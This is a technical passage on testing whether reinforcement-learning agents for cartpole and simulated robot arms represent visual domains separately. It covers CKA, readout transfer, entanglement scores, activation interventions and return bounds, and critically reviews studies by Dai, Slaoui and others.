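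Let X hold the white activations and Y the black ones, with a row for each state and a column for each unit. After subtracting each column's average, linear CKA is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is now the square root of the sum of all squared entries of a matrix. The result runs from 0 to 1. In effect, CKA checks whether states that resemble each other in one set also resemble each other in the other set.

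Subtracting the averages gives the two states above first coordinates of −1 and 1 on white. On black, they are −1 and 1 with the offset, and 1 and −1 with the reversed code. All second coordinates become 0. The only non-zero entry of YᵀX is 2 with the offset and −2 with the reversed code, so its square is 4 in both cases. ‖XᵀX‖ and ‖YᵀY‖ are always 2, so CKA is 4 / (2 × 2) = 1 for both codes.

CKA is 1 for any two distinct vectors per domain, but adding states doesn't solve the problem. If every activation has the opposite sign for black across 500 states, CKA is still exactly 1. Subtracting each domain's average removes any offset between the domains, and rotating or reflecting either set of activations doesn't change the result.

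Ignoring rotations and reflections makes sense when comparing two networks, because each network has its own later layers, whose weights can compensate. Kornblith and colleagues note that multiplying a layer's activations by an invertible matrix, and the next layer's weights by its inverse, leaves the network's output unchanged. A single agent, however, uses the same later layers for every domain, so its weights cannot compensate for a change on black without also affecting white. For example, if the agent pushes right whenever the first coordinate exceeds 1, it pushes right in state 2 on white but left in the same state under the reversed code.

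A CKA well below 1 between colours means that the two encodings differ by more than an offset, a rotation or a change of overall scale, but the difference may lie in units that do not affect the output.

Canonical correlation analysis, a related method, is unaffected by even more changes to the activations, including any invertible linear transformation. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure with this property gives the same result for all full-rank representations when the layer has at least as many units as there are examples. The recording plan has 512 units and 500 states per colour, so canonical correlation would be useless unless we recorded more states or reduced the dimensions first.

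### Transferring a readout between domains

A better test is to fit a set of weights in one domain and apply them unchanged in another. The agent's later layers also have to process every domain with fixed weights. For tilt, the steps are as follows.

1. Divide the 500 states into 400 for fitting and 100 for testing, keeping each episode together.
2. On white, fit weights w and a constant c so that w · h + c predicts the tilt in the 400 fitting states.
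3. Apply the same w and c to the 100 test states on white and on every other colour.
4. Repeat with each colour as the fitting colour, which gives an 8 × 8 table of errors.

The fit needs a penalty on large weights, because 400 states cannot determine 512 weights and an unpenalised readout could match even random tilts perfectly. The researcher should choose the penalty's strength using only the fitting states.

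In the two-state example, a readout fitted on white uses only the first coordinate, because the second never varies there. On black, it classifies both states correctly if the domains differ only by an offset, and both incorrectly if the code is reversed. Its accuracy on black therefore distinguishes two cases with the same silhouette, entanglement score and CKA.

A control readout fitted to shuffled tilts gives a baseline for judging a readout's error. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which read locations out of language models, shuffled the target values ten times, averaged the resulting errors, and computed the error reduction, 1 − real error / control error. If the control error for tilt is 4°, a readout fitted on white with an error of 1° on white and 1.2° on green has error reductions of 0.75 and 0.70, so it transfers well to green. If its error on blue is 6°, the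 error reduction is −0.5, and the readout is worse on blue than one fitted to shuffled tilts.

An offset can also cause poor transfer if it points along the readout's direction. For example, blue might raise every predicted tilt by 3°. Subtracting each colour's average activation vector before fitting and testing would correct this but would not repair a reversed code. Comparing the errors with and without this step helps distinguish an offset from a change in encoding. The agent's later layers receive activations without this subtraction, so the uncorrected error is more relevant to the agent's own computation.

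A readout of the preferred push works the same way, but uses a classifier instead of predicting the tilt. Each coloured copy should be labelled with the push that the agent prefers for that state on white. If the labels were the agent's choices on each colour, a readout could score well by reproducing the agent's mistakes. In the last hidden layer of a DQN, the output weights already form such a readout, so it doesn't need to be fitted.

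Later layers may be able to treat two domains alike even when a readout transfers poorly between them. If the layer encodes tilt in the first unit for white and in the second for green, a readout fitted on white ignores the second unit and fails on green. A readout fitted on both colours can weight the units equally and succeed on both, as the toy agent's output layer does. With eight colours, the researcher can fit a readout on seven and test it on the eighth, leaving out each colour in turn. If every test succeeds, the layer encodes tilt so that one set of weights can read it even in a colour left out of the fit.

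A readout can transfer well between domains even if the agent's output layer responds to the difference between them. In the toy layer with an offset of 5 in the third unit, a readout fitted on white does not use that unit, so it predicts the tilt perfectly on green, but the agent's output layer may use it.

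## Worked example: robot arms under changed visuals

Slaoui and colleagues concluded that a randomised cartpole agent learns different representations for different colours. Dai and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion for simulated robot arms, finding that activations from different visual conditions mixed more after randomised training. The figures below come from the revision they posted in February 2020. A peer-reviewed version appeared in *Neurocomputing* in 2022.

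### Eight kinds of agent

The agent earns its only reward, a single point, when the tip of the arm comes within 10 cm of a randomly placed red target. The Fetch arm's target lies within a 21 × 31 cm area on a table, and the agent moves the gripper by up to 5 cm along each of three axes. The Jaco task is harder because the target can be anywhere in a cube with 40 cm sides and the agent sets the speeds of six joints.

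At each step, the agent receives one camera image of 64 × 64 pixels. Some agents also receive joint input: the positions, angles and velocities of the arm's joints. For each of the two arms, the researchers trained agents with and without joint input, and with and without visual randomisation. They used five training seeds in each of the eight conditions, which gave 40 agents.

All the agents use the same network design, with two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer, a recurrent layer, and an output layer for the actions and the value estimate. The researchers trained them with PPO for up to about 20 million time steps. Randomisation changed the colours and textures of the arm, table, floor and sky at every time step, but not those of the target. It never changed the lighting, camera position or surface reflectivity.

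The tests start from the simulator's standard visuals and change one thing at a time. The changes are an extra yellow or blue sphere, an extra red cube, dim light, image noise, a reflective table or floor, a camera moved by 20 cm, and an invisible arm. Each test uses a fixed grid of 80 targets for Fetch or 250 for Jaco and allows 20 steps per attempt.

Dai and colleagues used these test scenarios as the classes for the entanglement score. Most of the scenarios vary something that stayed constant in training, so the score measures how much unfamiliar changes disturb a layer. Looking for separate routines would require comparing the training colours and textures with each other, which this score does not do.

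### Entanglement in the recurrent layer

The researchers scored four layers. The recurrent layer is the last one before the output, so it is the closest counterpart to the layer in the cartpole maps. The table gives the recurrent layer's scores for Jaco, with each group's success rate under standard visuals.

| Jaco agents | Score without randomisation | Score with randomisation | Success without randomisation | Success with randomisation |
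|---|---|---|---|---|
| With joint input | 0.66 | 1.37 | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Without joint input | 0.68 | 0.73 | 99.5% | 65.0% |

A score of L means that the typical (geometric mean) probability of picking a neighbour from the same scenario is e⁻ᴸ. With joint input, randomisation lowers this probability from 52% to 25%. The legend of the published maps lists seven scenarios. If the score used the same seven in equal numbers, complete mixing would give a probability of about 14%, or a score of 1.95. The scenarios therefore mix much more in the randomised agents, though not completely.

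Without joint input, the probability only falls from 51% to 48%, a change so small that another embedding seed might reverse it. So in this layer, one pair of Jaco conditions gives good support to the general claim that randomisation produces more entangled representations, while the other gives barely any.

Joint input raises the score only when combined with randomisation. Without randomisation, agents with and without joint input score almost the same. The invisible-arm test suggests a reason. When the arm was invisible, randomised Jaco agents with joint input still reached 92% of targets, while every other group of Jaco agents fell below 1%. The successful agents apparently locate the arm with its joint sensors and need the camera mainly for the target. Visual changes don't affect joint readings, so relying heavily on them would make the scenarios mix more.

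The randomised agents without joint input succeeded almost perfectly under randomised visuals but only 65% of the time under standard visuals. Dai and colleagues had expected standard visuals to fall within the randomised range, and they call the drop overfitting to the randomised visuals. Agents trained with visuals fixed within each episode had the same gap, so the constant redrawing was not the cause. "Normal" observations are already a difficult domain for the randomised agents without joint input, which makes their 0.73 hard to compare with the 0.68 of agents that handle such observations easily.

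### A temperature of zero and a score from a map

Dai and colleagues give the temperature of their score as T = 0, but their formula divides by T, so this cannot be right. Letting T approach zero doesn't produce their reported scores either. Suppose a point's nearest neighbour from its own scenario is at distance 2 and its nearest neighbour from another scenario is at distance 1. The point adds about (2² − 1²)/T to the sum, which is 30 at T = 0.1 and 300 at T = 0.01. As T shrinks, the average grows without limit if even one point is like this, and goes to zero if none is. Scores such as 0.66 and 1.37 must therefore come from some other temperature.

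They may have meant that they removed the temperature as Frosst and colleagues did, by taking the lowest score over all temperatures. That procedure could produce the scores in the table. If they used a fixed temperature instead, the comparison between agents also depends on the scale of each map.

The scale of the map matters because Dai and colleagues computed the score from two-dimensional t-SNE coordinates, whereas Frosst and colleagues defined it for raw inputs or hidden-layer activations. The impostor datasets of Bergam and colleagues have the same t-SNE solutions as much more clearly separated data, so they could also have the same scores.

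Randomised training gave the second convolutional layer larger weights, which can make its activations larger, but rescaling the activations does not change the lowest score over all temperatures, even without a projection. If the layer's width is the problem, cosine distance is an option. Frosst and colleagues switched to it to keep the calculation stable in a network with large hidden layers.

Their results also show that findings from one layer may not generalise to others. They compared an ordinary digit classifier with one trained to resist deliberately misleading images, using 128 test images, T = 100 and the digits as classes. Robust training raised the score from 0.75 to 1.97 in the second convolutional layer but lowered it from 1.75 to 0.46 in the fully connected layer.

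The states are also probably not matched across scenarios. Dai and colleagues say the activations were taken under the different test scenarios, which suggests that each agent ran separately in each one. An arm that gets stuck may produce near-identical frames until the 20 steps run out, which can lower the score without any change in how the layer encodes a state. Agents trained without randomisation failed more often in most of the Jaco tests with joint input, and this may explain part of the difference between 0.66 and 1.37.

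### Scenarios that mix and arms that still miss

The published PCA, t-SNE and UMAP maps show the Jaco agents with joint input. The next table compares the typical pattern on the maps with success rates averaged over all seeds and targets.

| Test scenario | Position on the maps relative to normal observations | Success without randomisation | Success with randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra sphere, yellow | mixed* | 45% | 99% |
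| Extra sphere, blue | mixed* | 91% | 99% |
| Extra red cube | mixed | 26% | 97% |
| Camera moved 20 cm | mixed | 40% | 36% |
| Reflective floor | mixed only in randomised agents | 62% | 95% |
| Image noise | apart | 48% | 90% |
| Dim light | apart | 59% | 44% |

\* The legend has a single entry for a change of colour and does not specify which sphere it means.

Reflection fits the idea that mixing goes with robustness. Its activations mix with normal ones only in the randomised agents, which cope with it much better. The red cube contradicts the idea, because its activations mix with normal ones even in the agents without randomisation, which then miss three quarters of the targets. Those agents also do badly with the yellow sphere, which has a red component on screen, and much better with the blue one. Dai and colleagues infer that these agents mainly look for large patches of red. A small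 extra object changes few pixels, so it may hardly move the activation vector even when the arm goes to the wrong object.

The moved camera is a similar case. Activations from its images mix with normal ones in both groups, and both groups miss most of the targets. Here the shared encoding may even cause the misses. If the network encodes an image from the new camera position as if it came from the old one, it will place the target in the wrong spot.

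Noisy and dimly lit observations mix least with normal ones on the map, but the randomised agents' success falls to 90% with noise and 44% in dim light. Separation on the map therefore doesn't predict which of the two changes will be harmful. The clusters for noise may reflect an offset that has little effect on the output layer.

A higher entanglement score does not always go with better performance. In dim light, the randomised Jaco agents with joint input succeeded 44% of the time, against 59% for those without randomisation, despite having about twice the score. Without joint input, randomisation lowered success from 87% to 47% in dim light, from 73% to 43% with reflections, and from 64% to 58% with noise. Part of this drop comes from the randomised agents' lower success under standard visuals, which was 65%. Relative to each group's success under standard visuals, the randomised agents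 lost less to noise but more to dim light and reflections.

Randomisation worked better for Fetch. With reflections, it raised success from 45% to 97% without joint input and from 57% to 99% with it. In dim light, it raised success from 47% to 89% without joint input and from 33% to 98% with it. Noise hardly affected any Fetch agent, and success was 97% or more in all four conditions. The effect of randomisation therefore depended on the arm, the sensors and the visual change.

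*Sample efficiency, transfer learning and interpretability for deep reinforcement learning* (Arulkumaran, 2020), a doctoral thesis by one of the researchers, overstates the result when it takes the greater entanglement as quantitative evidence that the agents are invariant to the irrelevant factors. The red cube and the moved camera show that activations can overlap while the agent's success collapses, and even the highest Jaco score in the recurrent layer falls short of complete mixing.

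### Freezing the recurrent state

Dai and colleagues tested Fetch agents that had no joint input by replacing their recurrent state with its average. Success fell by about a third in agents trained with randomisation, but hardly at all in those trained without it. They used the average because setting the state to zero might have harmed an agent that used it only as a constant. Arulkumaran reports that all the agents trained with randomisation appear to combine information over time.

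The test does not show that the memory keeps track of the current domain. Freezing the state removes everything in it that varies, so the loss of any useful varying content would produce a drop. The memory might store the position of a target that the gripper now hides, or it might average several uncertain estimates of the target's position. If the estimate from each randomly coloured frame has a typical error of 12 cm, averaging four independent estimates halves the error to 6 cm, which is inside the 10 cm limit. An agent could learn to average estimates in training and keep doing so under standard visuals without representing the domain.

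These agents had little reason to track a domain during training, because the visuals changed at every step and the look of one frame carried no information about the look of the next. The agents whose visuals stayed fixed for each episode would have had more reason to do so. To test this, a researcher could replay the same movements under several fixed looks and check whether a classifier can identify the look from those agents' recurrent state.

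In a separate test, the researchers reset one layer at a time to its weights from earlier in training or from before training began. Nearly all agents still worked fairly well after the recurrent layer went back to its untrained weights. The randomised Jaco agents without joint input were an exception, because every layer mattered to some extent. Random recurrent weights also carry traces of earlier inputs forward, so an agent can evidently depend on remembered information without having learned much in the recurrent layer. The mixing of scenarios in that layer may likewise come largely from the layers before it.

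### Reconciling the two studies

The studies seem to disagree because they compare randomised agents with different alternatives. Dai and colleagues compare them with agents trained on a single look. Slaoui and colleagues base their conclusion about representations on a comparison with the regularised agent, whose loss penalised differences between colours. A randomised agent can be less sensitive to visual changes than an agent trained on a single look and still be more sensitive than the regularised agent.

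The spread of the cartpole value estimates across colours follows this order, with the largest spread for the normal agent and the smallest for the regularised one. The difference between the normal and randomised agents is in the same direction as the one Dai and colleagues found. The cartpole maps covered only the randomised and regularised agents.

That removes the contradiction, but the robot study still doesn't replicate the cartpole one, because almost everything else differs too.

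| | Cartpole | Robot arms |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Balance a pole with two possible pushes | Reach a target by setting three or six action values |
| Training algorithm | DQN | PPO |
| Information about the past | Three stacked frames | Recurrent layer |
| Other sensors | None | Joint input for half the agents |
| Layers examined | Last hidden layer | Four layers, including the recurrent one |
| Domains compared | Background colours, mostly from the training range | Standard visuals and changes mostly absent from training |
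| Timing of randomisation | Once per episode | Every time step |
| Recorded states | Matched in the two main maps | Probably separate runs |
| Evidence on separation | t-SNE maps judged by eye, and the spread of values | Entanglement scores on t-SNE maps |

The timing of randomisation may affect what the agents learn. A DQN corrects its estimate for one state using its own estimate for the next. If the background stays green for a whole episode, the network corrects its green estimates with other green estimates, so an error specific to green can feed back into itself. When the colours change at every step, the network corrects each estimate with one made under different colours, so it also learns to make its estimates agree across colours. PPO's value estimates partly depend on later estimates in the same way. This could make the robot agents' representations more alike across training visuals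 than the cartpole agent's, even if both tasks were equally hard.

Dai and colleagues' agents with fixed visuals in each episode could be used to check this, but the researchers compared only their success rates. Scoring these agents' activations for matched states in several training looks, alongside those of the agents with constantly changing visuals, would separate the effect of timing from the other differences. The missing comparison for cartpole is simpler and would involve giving the normal, randomised and regularised agents the same matched states, then computing the same set of separation measures for all three in the full activation space.

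## Testing whether separated activations change what the agent does

A full set of separation measures for the three cartpole agents would still leave open whether the background changes their pushes. Researchers can find out by comparing each agent's actions on matched states. If the agent picks actions at random with certain probabilities, the natural measure is the total variation distance, here for white and green backgrounds:

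D(s) = ½ Σₐ |π(a | s, white) − π(a | s, green)|

The sum runs over the possible actions, and π(a | s, white) is the probability of action a in state s on white. If an agent pushes right with probability 0.9 on white and 0.6 on green, then D = ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. The distance is 0 when the probabilities are equal and 1 when the agent never takes the same action on both backgrounds.

For a DQN without exploratory moves, D is 0 or 1 in each state, and its average is the share of states in which the push changes. Suppose the push differs between white and green in 15 of the recording plan's 500 states, or 3%. If the estimates for left and right in those states are 60.0 and 60.1 on white, the agent rates the two pushes as nearly equal, and the change may be harmless. If they are 40 and 60, the change is more worrying. Reporting the gap between the estimates alongside the share of changed pushes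 helps distinguish these cases.

Total variation is less useful for a robot arm with continuous joint speeds. For a deterministic policy, it is at its maximum of 1 even if the two actions are almost identical, so the distance between the actions is more informative. For robot models that generate actions from random noise, *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) describes using the same noise in both runs and comparing the trajectories that the predicted commands would produce.

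Comparing returns requires a separate run in each colour, because one changed action affects every later state. Starting the agent from the same states in each colour removes much of the noise. In the earlier example with one hopeless start in eight, the averages of 100 unrelated episodes per colour would typically differ by about 9 points by chance. With the same 100 starts in both colours, the hopeless ones cancel out.

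Together with the separation measures, the comparison of actions has four possible outcomes:

| Activations | Same actions on matched states | Different actions on matched states |
|---|---|---|
| Separated | Later layers ignore the difference or compensate for it | The separation may be the cause, which an intervention can test |
| Mixed | Consistent with shared processing | The measure missed a difference that matters, or the difference reaches the output by another route |

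The toy layer produces separated activations with the same actions when its third unit has a weight of zero. This outcome holds only for the states tested, which is another reason to include states from runs in several domains.

Activations can look mixed even when the agent's actions differ. If this happens in the last hidden layer of a DQN, the activations must differ in some way that the map or silhouette score did not show, perhaps by a small offset or a reversed code. In an earlier layer of a recurrent agent, the difference in actions could instead come from the agent's memory of previous frames.

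### How much a difference in actions can change the return

Slaoui and colleagues derived a limit on how far an agent's returns can differ between two domains that look different but have the same physics and rewards. They define K as the largest ratio, over all states and pairs of domains, of the total variation distance to the distance between the two versions of the input. Multiplying K by the largest distance between matched inputs gives δ, an upper bound on the total variation distance in every state. The rest of the argument uses δ in place of K and the input distances. Let r be the largest possible reward in absolute value.

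1. The expected return is the sum of the expected rewards at each step t, weighted by γᵗ. Let Dₜ be the total variation distance between the state–action pairs that the agent meets at step t in the two domains. The expected rewards at that step differ by at most 2r · Dₜ.
2. The pairs can differ because the agent is in different states or because it acts differently in the same state. Hence Dₜ ≤ Sₜ + δ, where Sₜ is the distance between the states alone.
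3. Because the physics is the same, the states at step t can differ only if the states or the actions at step t − 1 did. Hence Sₜ ≤ Sₜ₋₁ + δ. Both runs start from the same distribution of states, so S₀ = 0 and Sₜ ≤ tδ.
4. It follows that Dₜ ≤ (t + 1)δ. A total variation distance also cannot exceed 1.
5. Adding up all steps gives |η₁ − η₂| ≤ 2r Σₜ γᵗ min(1, (t + 1)δ), where η₁ and η₂ are the expected returns. Dropping the cap of 1 gives the looser limit 2rδ / (1 − γ)², because Σₜ (t + 1)γᵗ = 1 / (1 − γ)².

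With a maximum reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, (1 − γ)² is 0.0001. A policy difference of 0.001 then gives a loose limit of 20, and a difference of 0.01 gives 200. Returns lie between −100 and 100, so they can never differ by more than 200, and the second limit rules nothing out. Keeping the cap of 1 lowers it to about 127, which is still weak. The limit grows so quickly because the proof assumes that one different action can separate the two runs permanently, whereas a cartpole agent can often correct a bad push with the next one.

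If δ is the maximum total variation distance over all states, a single changed push by a DQN without exploration makes δ equal to 1, and the limit is useless. The proof also works if the researcher averages the distance at each time step over the states that the agent reaches in one of the domains, and takes the largest of these averages as δ. If the DQN's push changes in no more than 0.1% of those states at any step, δ is at most 0.001. The states have to come from the agent's own runs in that domain, because a pooled set of states would give a different average.

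A small policy difference thus guarantees similar returns, but a large one does not prove that the returns differ. For example, Slaoui and colleagues used a grid task with two equally good routes. The randomised agents had an 86% probability of taking the same route under both values of the irrelevant number. The regularised agents, which trained on +5 and were penalised for reacting to the change to −5, always took the same route under both values.

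Two routes chosen independently would coincide half the time. A figure of 86% would result if 28% of the agents chose a route separately for each value and the rest always used a single route. Slaoui and colleagues do not give the number of agents behind the 86%, so its uncertainty is unclear. When an agent reliably switches routes, the total variation distance at the fork is close to 1 and the limit on returns is very loose, yet the two returns are equal. Specialisation does not reduce reward here, although it could if one of the routes later became blocked.

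In the same grid, Slaoui and colleagues trained 20 regularised agents at each of several penalty strengths. They computed each agent's K from its action probabilities in all states and compared the resulting limit with the measured difference in returns. A stronger penalty lowered both. The useful finding is that the penalty made the policies depend less on the irrelevant number, because the theorem already guarantees that the measured differences stay below the limit.

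### Intervening on the activations

Comparing the agent's actions on green and white backgrounds shows that the background matters, but not which part of the activations is responsible. To identify that part, researchers can keep the input fixed, alter the activations of one layer, and let the remaining layers compute the action. The simplest alteration removes the domain offset, which is the average over matched states of the green-background activations minus the white-background activations. Researchers subtract this offset from every green-background activation vector and check whether the action now matches the one on the white background.

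For the toy layer, whose activations on white are (θ, 0, 0), the results would be as follows.

| Activations on green | Weight w | Different push before? | Different push after removing the offset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (θ, 0, 5) | 0 | no | no |
| (θ, 0, 5) | 0.1 | yes, for slight left tilts | no |
| (−θ, 0, 0), with left and right tilts balanced | any | yes | yes |

If the difference disappears, as in the second row, the offset was enough to explain it. If it remains, as with the reversed code, the background changes how the layer encodes the state. The average has to come from matched states, because with separate runs the subtraction would also remove any difference in average tilt, and that alone could make the agent push the wrong way.

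In the last hidden layer of a DQN, a researcher can calculate the offset's effect by hand. The offset changes the estimated value of each push by its dot product with that push's output weights, and the agent's choice can change only if these two changes differ. In earlier layers, the effect passes through further non-linear steps, so the researcher has to run the rest of the network.

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports a similar experiment on a language model that learned a board game by reinforcement learning. The experimenters took the average difference in activations between positions with X to move and O to move as a direction, and added multiples of it at each of six layers. In the middle layers, where training had reorganised this direction, it did not by itself determine the move. A direction that clearly separates two groups may therefore have little influence on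 the action.

In a layer swap, the researcher replaces the activations on green with those for the same state on white. If all the information passes through that layer and the researcher swaps every unit, the agent must act as it does on white, whether or not the separation is harmful. A swap is therefore informative only if it leaves part of the original representation in place. The researcher can swap one group of units, or only the position along the direction that a domain classifier uses. In a recurrent agent, swapping the current image features and the memory separately shows whether the present colour or the history under that colour changes the action.

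Partial swaps can miss information that is spread over a network. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested swaps by moving either the agent or its goal and swapping in activations from the altered situation. It used only cases where the model acted optimally in both situations and the two situations shared no optimal action. Swapping a single layer changed the action in none of 456 runs, while swapping all layers always changed it. In 144 control runs where the best action stayed the same, the model's action never changed. A null result from one layer would therefore have been poor evidence that the model ignored its position.

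The direction of a change in action matters as well as its size. *STAGE* (2026) includes a preliminary test on OpenVLA, a robot policy trained by imitation, not reinforcement learning. In 100 examples, the test changed the target object and inserted the new target's layer-16 activations into the original run. The action moved by 1.135 on average, close to the average distance of 1.290 between the original action and the new target's action. But it moved closer to the new target's action in only 37% of examples, and the average distance to that action rose slightly, from 1.290 to 1.344. *STAGE* interprets this as a sign that readable information transfers only weakly to the action, but cautions that the result does not prove the action decoder ignores the representation.

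For continuous actions, one simple score combines the size and direction of the change. Let a be the action on green, b the action on white, and c the action on green after the swap. Then (c − a) · (b − a) / ‖b − a‖² is 1 if the swap fully restores the action on white, 0 if it has no effect in that direction, and negative if it increases the difference. The score should exclude states where a and b are almost equal, because dividing by such a small difference would magnify noise.

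### Activations that the network never produces

Altering activations can produce a vector that never occurs in normal operation, and the network's response to it may reveal little about normal behaviour. The toy layer that encodes tilt in its first unit on white and in its second on green produces the same actions on both backgrounds. If a researcher replaces only the first unit on white with its value on green, the vector becomes (0, 0, 0) at every tilt, and the agent always pushes left. This happens because the swap deletes the tilt, but it could be mistaken for a strong effect of colour.

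Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that interventions commonly push activations outside their natural range. Suppose the natural activations of two units fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. They prove that swapping single coordinates will eventually leave the natural range for almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also found such shifts in practice with three common methods, one of which moves activations by the average difference between two groups, much like removing an offset.

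An unnatural activation is harmless if the later layers do not respond to the unnatural part, such as the toy layer's third unit when w = 0. Grant and colleagues contrast this with changes that activate normally silent pathways. Suppose a later unit outputs zero until its input exceeds 10, and natural inputs never exceed 8. An intervention that raises the input to 12 activates this unit, which is always silent in normal play. The agent might then take the action the researcher predicted, but because of this unit rather than the mechanism the researcher hypothesized.

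Subtracting an offset can also create impossible values because many networks set negative outputs to zero. If green raises a unit by 2 on average but only from 0 to 0.5 in one state, subtracting 2 leaves −1.5, which the layer could not have produced. A researcher can check for this by comparing the distance from each altered vector to the nearest unaltered vector with the usual distance between neighbouring unaltered vectors. As another control, the researcher can shift the activations by the same length in random directions. If random shifts change the push just as often, the effect is not specific to colour.

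To measure the loss of reward, the researcher can apply the intervention at every step of new episodes on green, since changes in the agent's pushes on recorded states do not show whether it loses reward. If removing the offset raises the return on green to its level on white, the offset probably caused most of the loss.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes interventions on an agent playing a box-pushing puzzle. The experimenters trained classifiers to read the agent's plan for each square from its recurrent state. They then added the classifiers' weight vectors to that state, for example to mark a square as one the agent would never step onto, and observed the effect on its plan and behaviour. In a domain study, the corresponding step would add a colour classifier's vector for green while the background stays white.

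### Training for invariance as a test

Researchers can also train new agents with a penalty on domain separation and see whether their returns improve. This tests the training method rather than the original agent, because the penalty may change much else in the network. Slaoui and colleagues tried such a penalty in CarRacing, a driving task in which part of the background changes colour. They trained the agents with PPO, using all possible colours and five training seeds per method.

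The agents with the penalty learned the task and drove well on a wide range of backgrounds. Those trained with a larger penalty scored better on changed backgrounds. Dropout and weight decay, two general methods for reducing overfitting, improved learning on the original background. Dropout also helped slightly on the others, but weight decay did not. Ordinary randomisation failed to train a working agent, and so did EPOpt, which here trained only on the domains where the agent scored below average.

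The comparison with dropout and weight decay suggests that the benefit did not come from regularisation in general. But only the penalised agents saw the coloured images without having to drive on them, so the extra images alone may explain the benefit. Training an agent to estimate values from both white and coloured images, with no penalty on the distance between them, would test this. The randomised agent's failure is also only weak evidence against separate representations, because an agent may fail to learn to drive for many reasons.

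In 2019, Aractingi and colleagues proposed penalising differences in the network's output instead of its hidden layer. This is attractive for diagnosis because the hidden layer can still separate the domains as long as the actions agree. Slaoui and colleagues compared several strengths of this output penalty on cartpole, with 10 training seeds. Stronger penalties made scores more consistent across colours but slowed or impaired learning. The strength of the hidden-layer penalty affected scores on other colours but not on the original background.

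They attribute the difference to competition between the output penalty and the ordinary learning loss. In their own method, only the ordinary loss trains the final layer. Another possible reason is that a network can partly reduce a hidden-layer penalty by shrinking its activations, while value estimates have to keep the scale of the returns. A penalty of the same nominal strength may therefore constrain the output more than a hidden layer. Measuring separation in the hidden layers of the output-penalised agents would be worthwhile. If these agents separated colours and still scored evenly, that would show that separation is compatible with robust behaviour.

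Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, make a theoretical case for bringing representations together. They bound the gap between an agent's returns in a clean training environment and in a test environment with distracting visuals. One term of the bound is

Lᵣ · L_π · ϱ · (1 − γᵀ⁺¹) / (1 − γ)

where ϱ is the largest distance between the representations of a state with and without the distraction. L_π limits how quickly the action changes with the representation, Lᵣ limits how quickly the reward changes with the action, and T + 1 is the number of steps. If both constants are 1, γ is 0.99 and an episode has 1,000 steps, a ϱ of 0.1 allows the return to change by about 10. Other terms cover differences in physics and starting states, and the limited number of training episodes.

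The gap can be small even when the representation distance ϱ is large, because the bound only limits how large the gap can be. In the toy layer, for example, an offset of 5 and a weight of zero give a large ϱ and no gap. Lyu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a small gap requires a small ϱ, because ϱ is the only factor in the bound that a designer can control. The proof also compares rewards along one fixed sequence of states, so this term omits the effect of changed actions on later states. The limit from Slaoui and colleagues accounts for that effect with its factor of t + 1.

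The experiments compared six algorithms on simulated control tasks, with five training seeds and 100 episodes per setting. They replaced the backgrounds with videos or changed the colours but kept the underlying trajectory the same, so the states matched. DrQ, which often fails on new visuals, usually changed the most in both representation and action. SODA, SVEA and PIE-G, which are known to generalise better, changed little on most tasks.

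Distances between representations are hard to compare across algorithms because each network has its own scale. Differences in action are easier to interpret because all the agents control the same simulated bodies. Smaller representation changes tend to accompany better generalisation, but the algorithms also differ in many other ways. PIE-G, for example, uses an image network pre-trained on a large collection of photographs. The results therefore cannot establish that reducing the representation changes in a given agent would improve its generalisation.

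### When knowing the domain helps

In all these tests, a response to the domain counts as a fault, which is reasonable for background colour. When the physics varies, an agent that can identify the domain may perform better. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) measured this benefit for a four-legged walking robot. During training, the policy receives eight numbers that encode the load, motor strength, friction and terrain height. These settings are unknown on a real robot, so a second network estimates the eight numbers from the last half-second of movement. The table gives success rates in simulated tests, averaged over three training runs with 1,000 episodes each.

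| Policy | Success |
|---|---|
| Trained without any encoding of the physics | 62.4% |
| Uses the estimated encoding | 73.5% |
| Same policy with the estimator switched off | 52.1% |
| Uses the true encoding | 76.2% |

Switching off the estimator lowers success by 21.4 percentage points, but this overstates the value of the domain information, because a policy that has learned to rely on the encoding does worse without it than one that never had it. A fairer comparison is between the policy with the estimator, which succeeds 73.5% of the time, and a policy trained without the encoding, which succeeds 62.4% of the time, a difference of 11.1 points. A related method that estimated the physical settings instead of the eight-number encoding reached only 56.5%. Kumar and colleagues argue that the policy needs only information about how its behaviour should change, and that recovering the exact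 settings is difficult and unnecessary.

Recurrent agents can learn to identify the physics without any such estimator. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained a recurrent policy on simulated hands and cubes with widely varying physics. It then ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand had to flip the cube 50 times. The average time per flip fell by about 1.6 seconds over the course of a trial, to roughly 4 seconds. These averages include only trials that reached all 50 flips, because otherwise trials with harder physics would have dropped out along the way and made the average appear to improve.

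In some trials the researchers reset the policy's memory after the 10th and 30th flips, leaving the physics unchanged. The next flips took longer, and then the policy sped up again. In other trials they changed the physics and left the memory alone. The flips again slowed down, but the hand was also more likely to drop the cube or fail in some other way. Outdated information about the domain therefore seems to have been more harmful than none. The reset does not isolate the effect of losing that information, since it also erases the memory of the cube's recent motion, but together the two kinds of trials are good evidence that the policy adapts to the domain.

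The researchers also trained small classifiers to predict from the memory whether a physical setting was above or below average. For the Rubik's Cube policy, the classifiers were correct over 80% of the time for the cube's size but only 50–60% for its mass, where guessing would give 50%. A simpler policy that turned a block had more information about mass. The researchers suggest this is because the simpler policy tossed the block, while the Rubik's Cube policy turned the cube more carefully. If so, the separation between domains depends on what the task requires as well as how much the domains differ.

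A difference in appearance can also be useful if it indicates a difference in physics. In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained robot policies to push a T-shaped object to a target position by imitating a mixture of simulated and real demonstrations. Classifiers could tell simulation from reality with 100% accuracy from the policies' image features, and with 74.2% to 93% accuracy from the final activations of four policies, so the policies kept much of this information up to their last layer.

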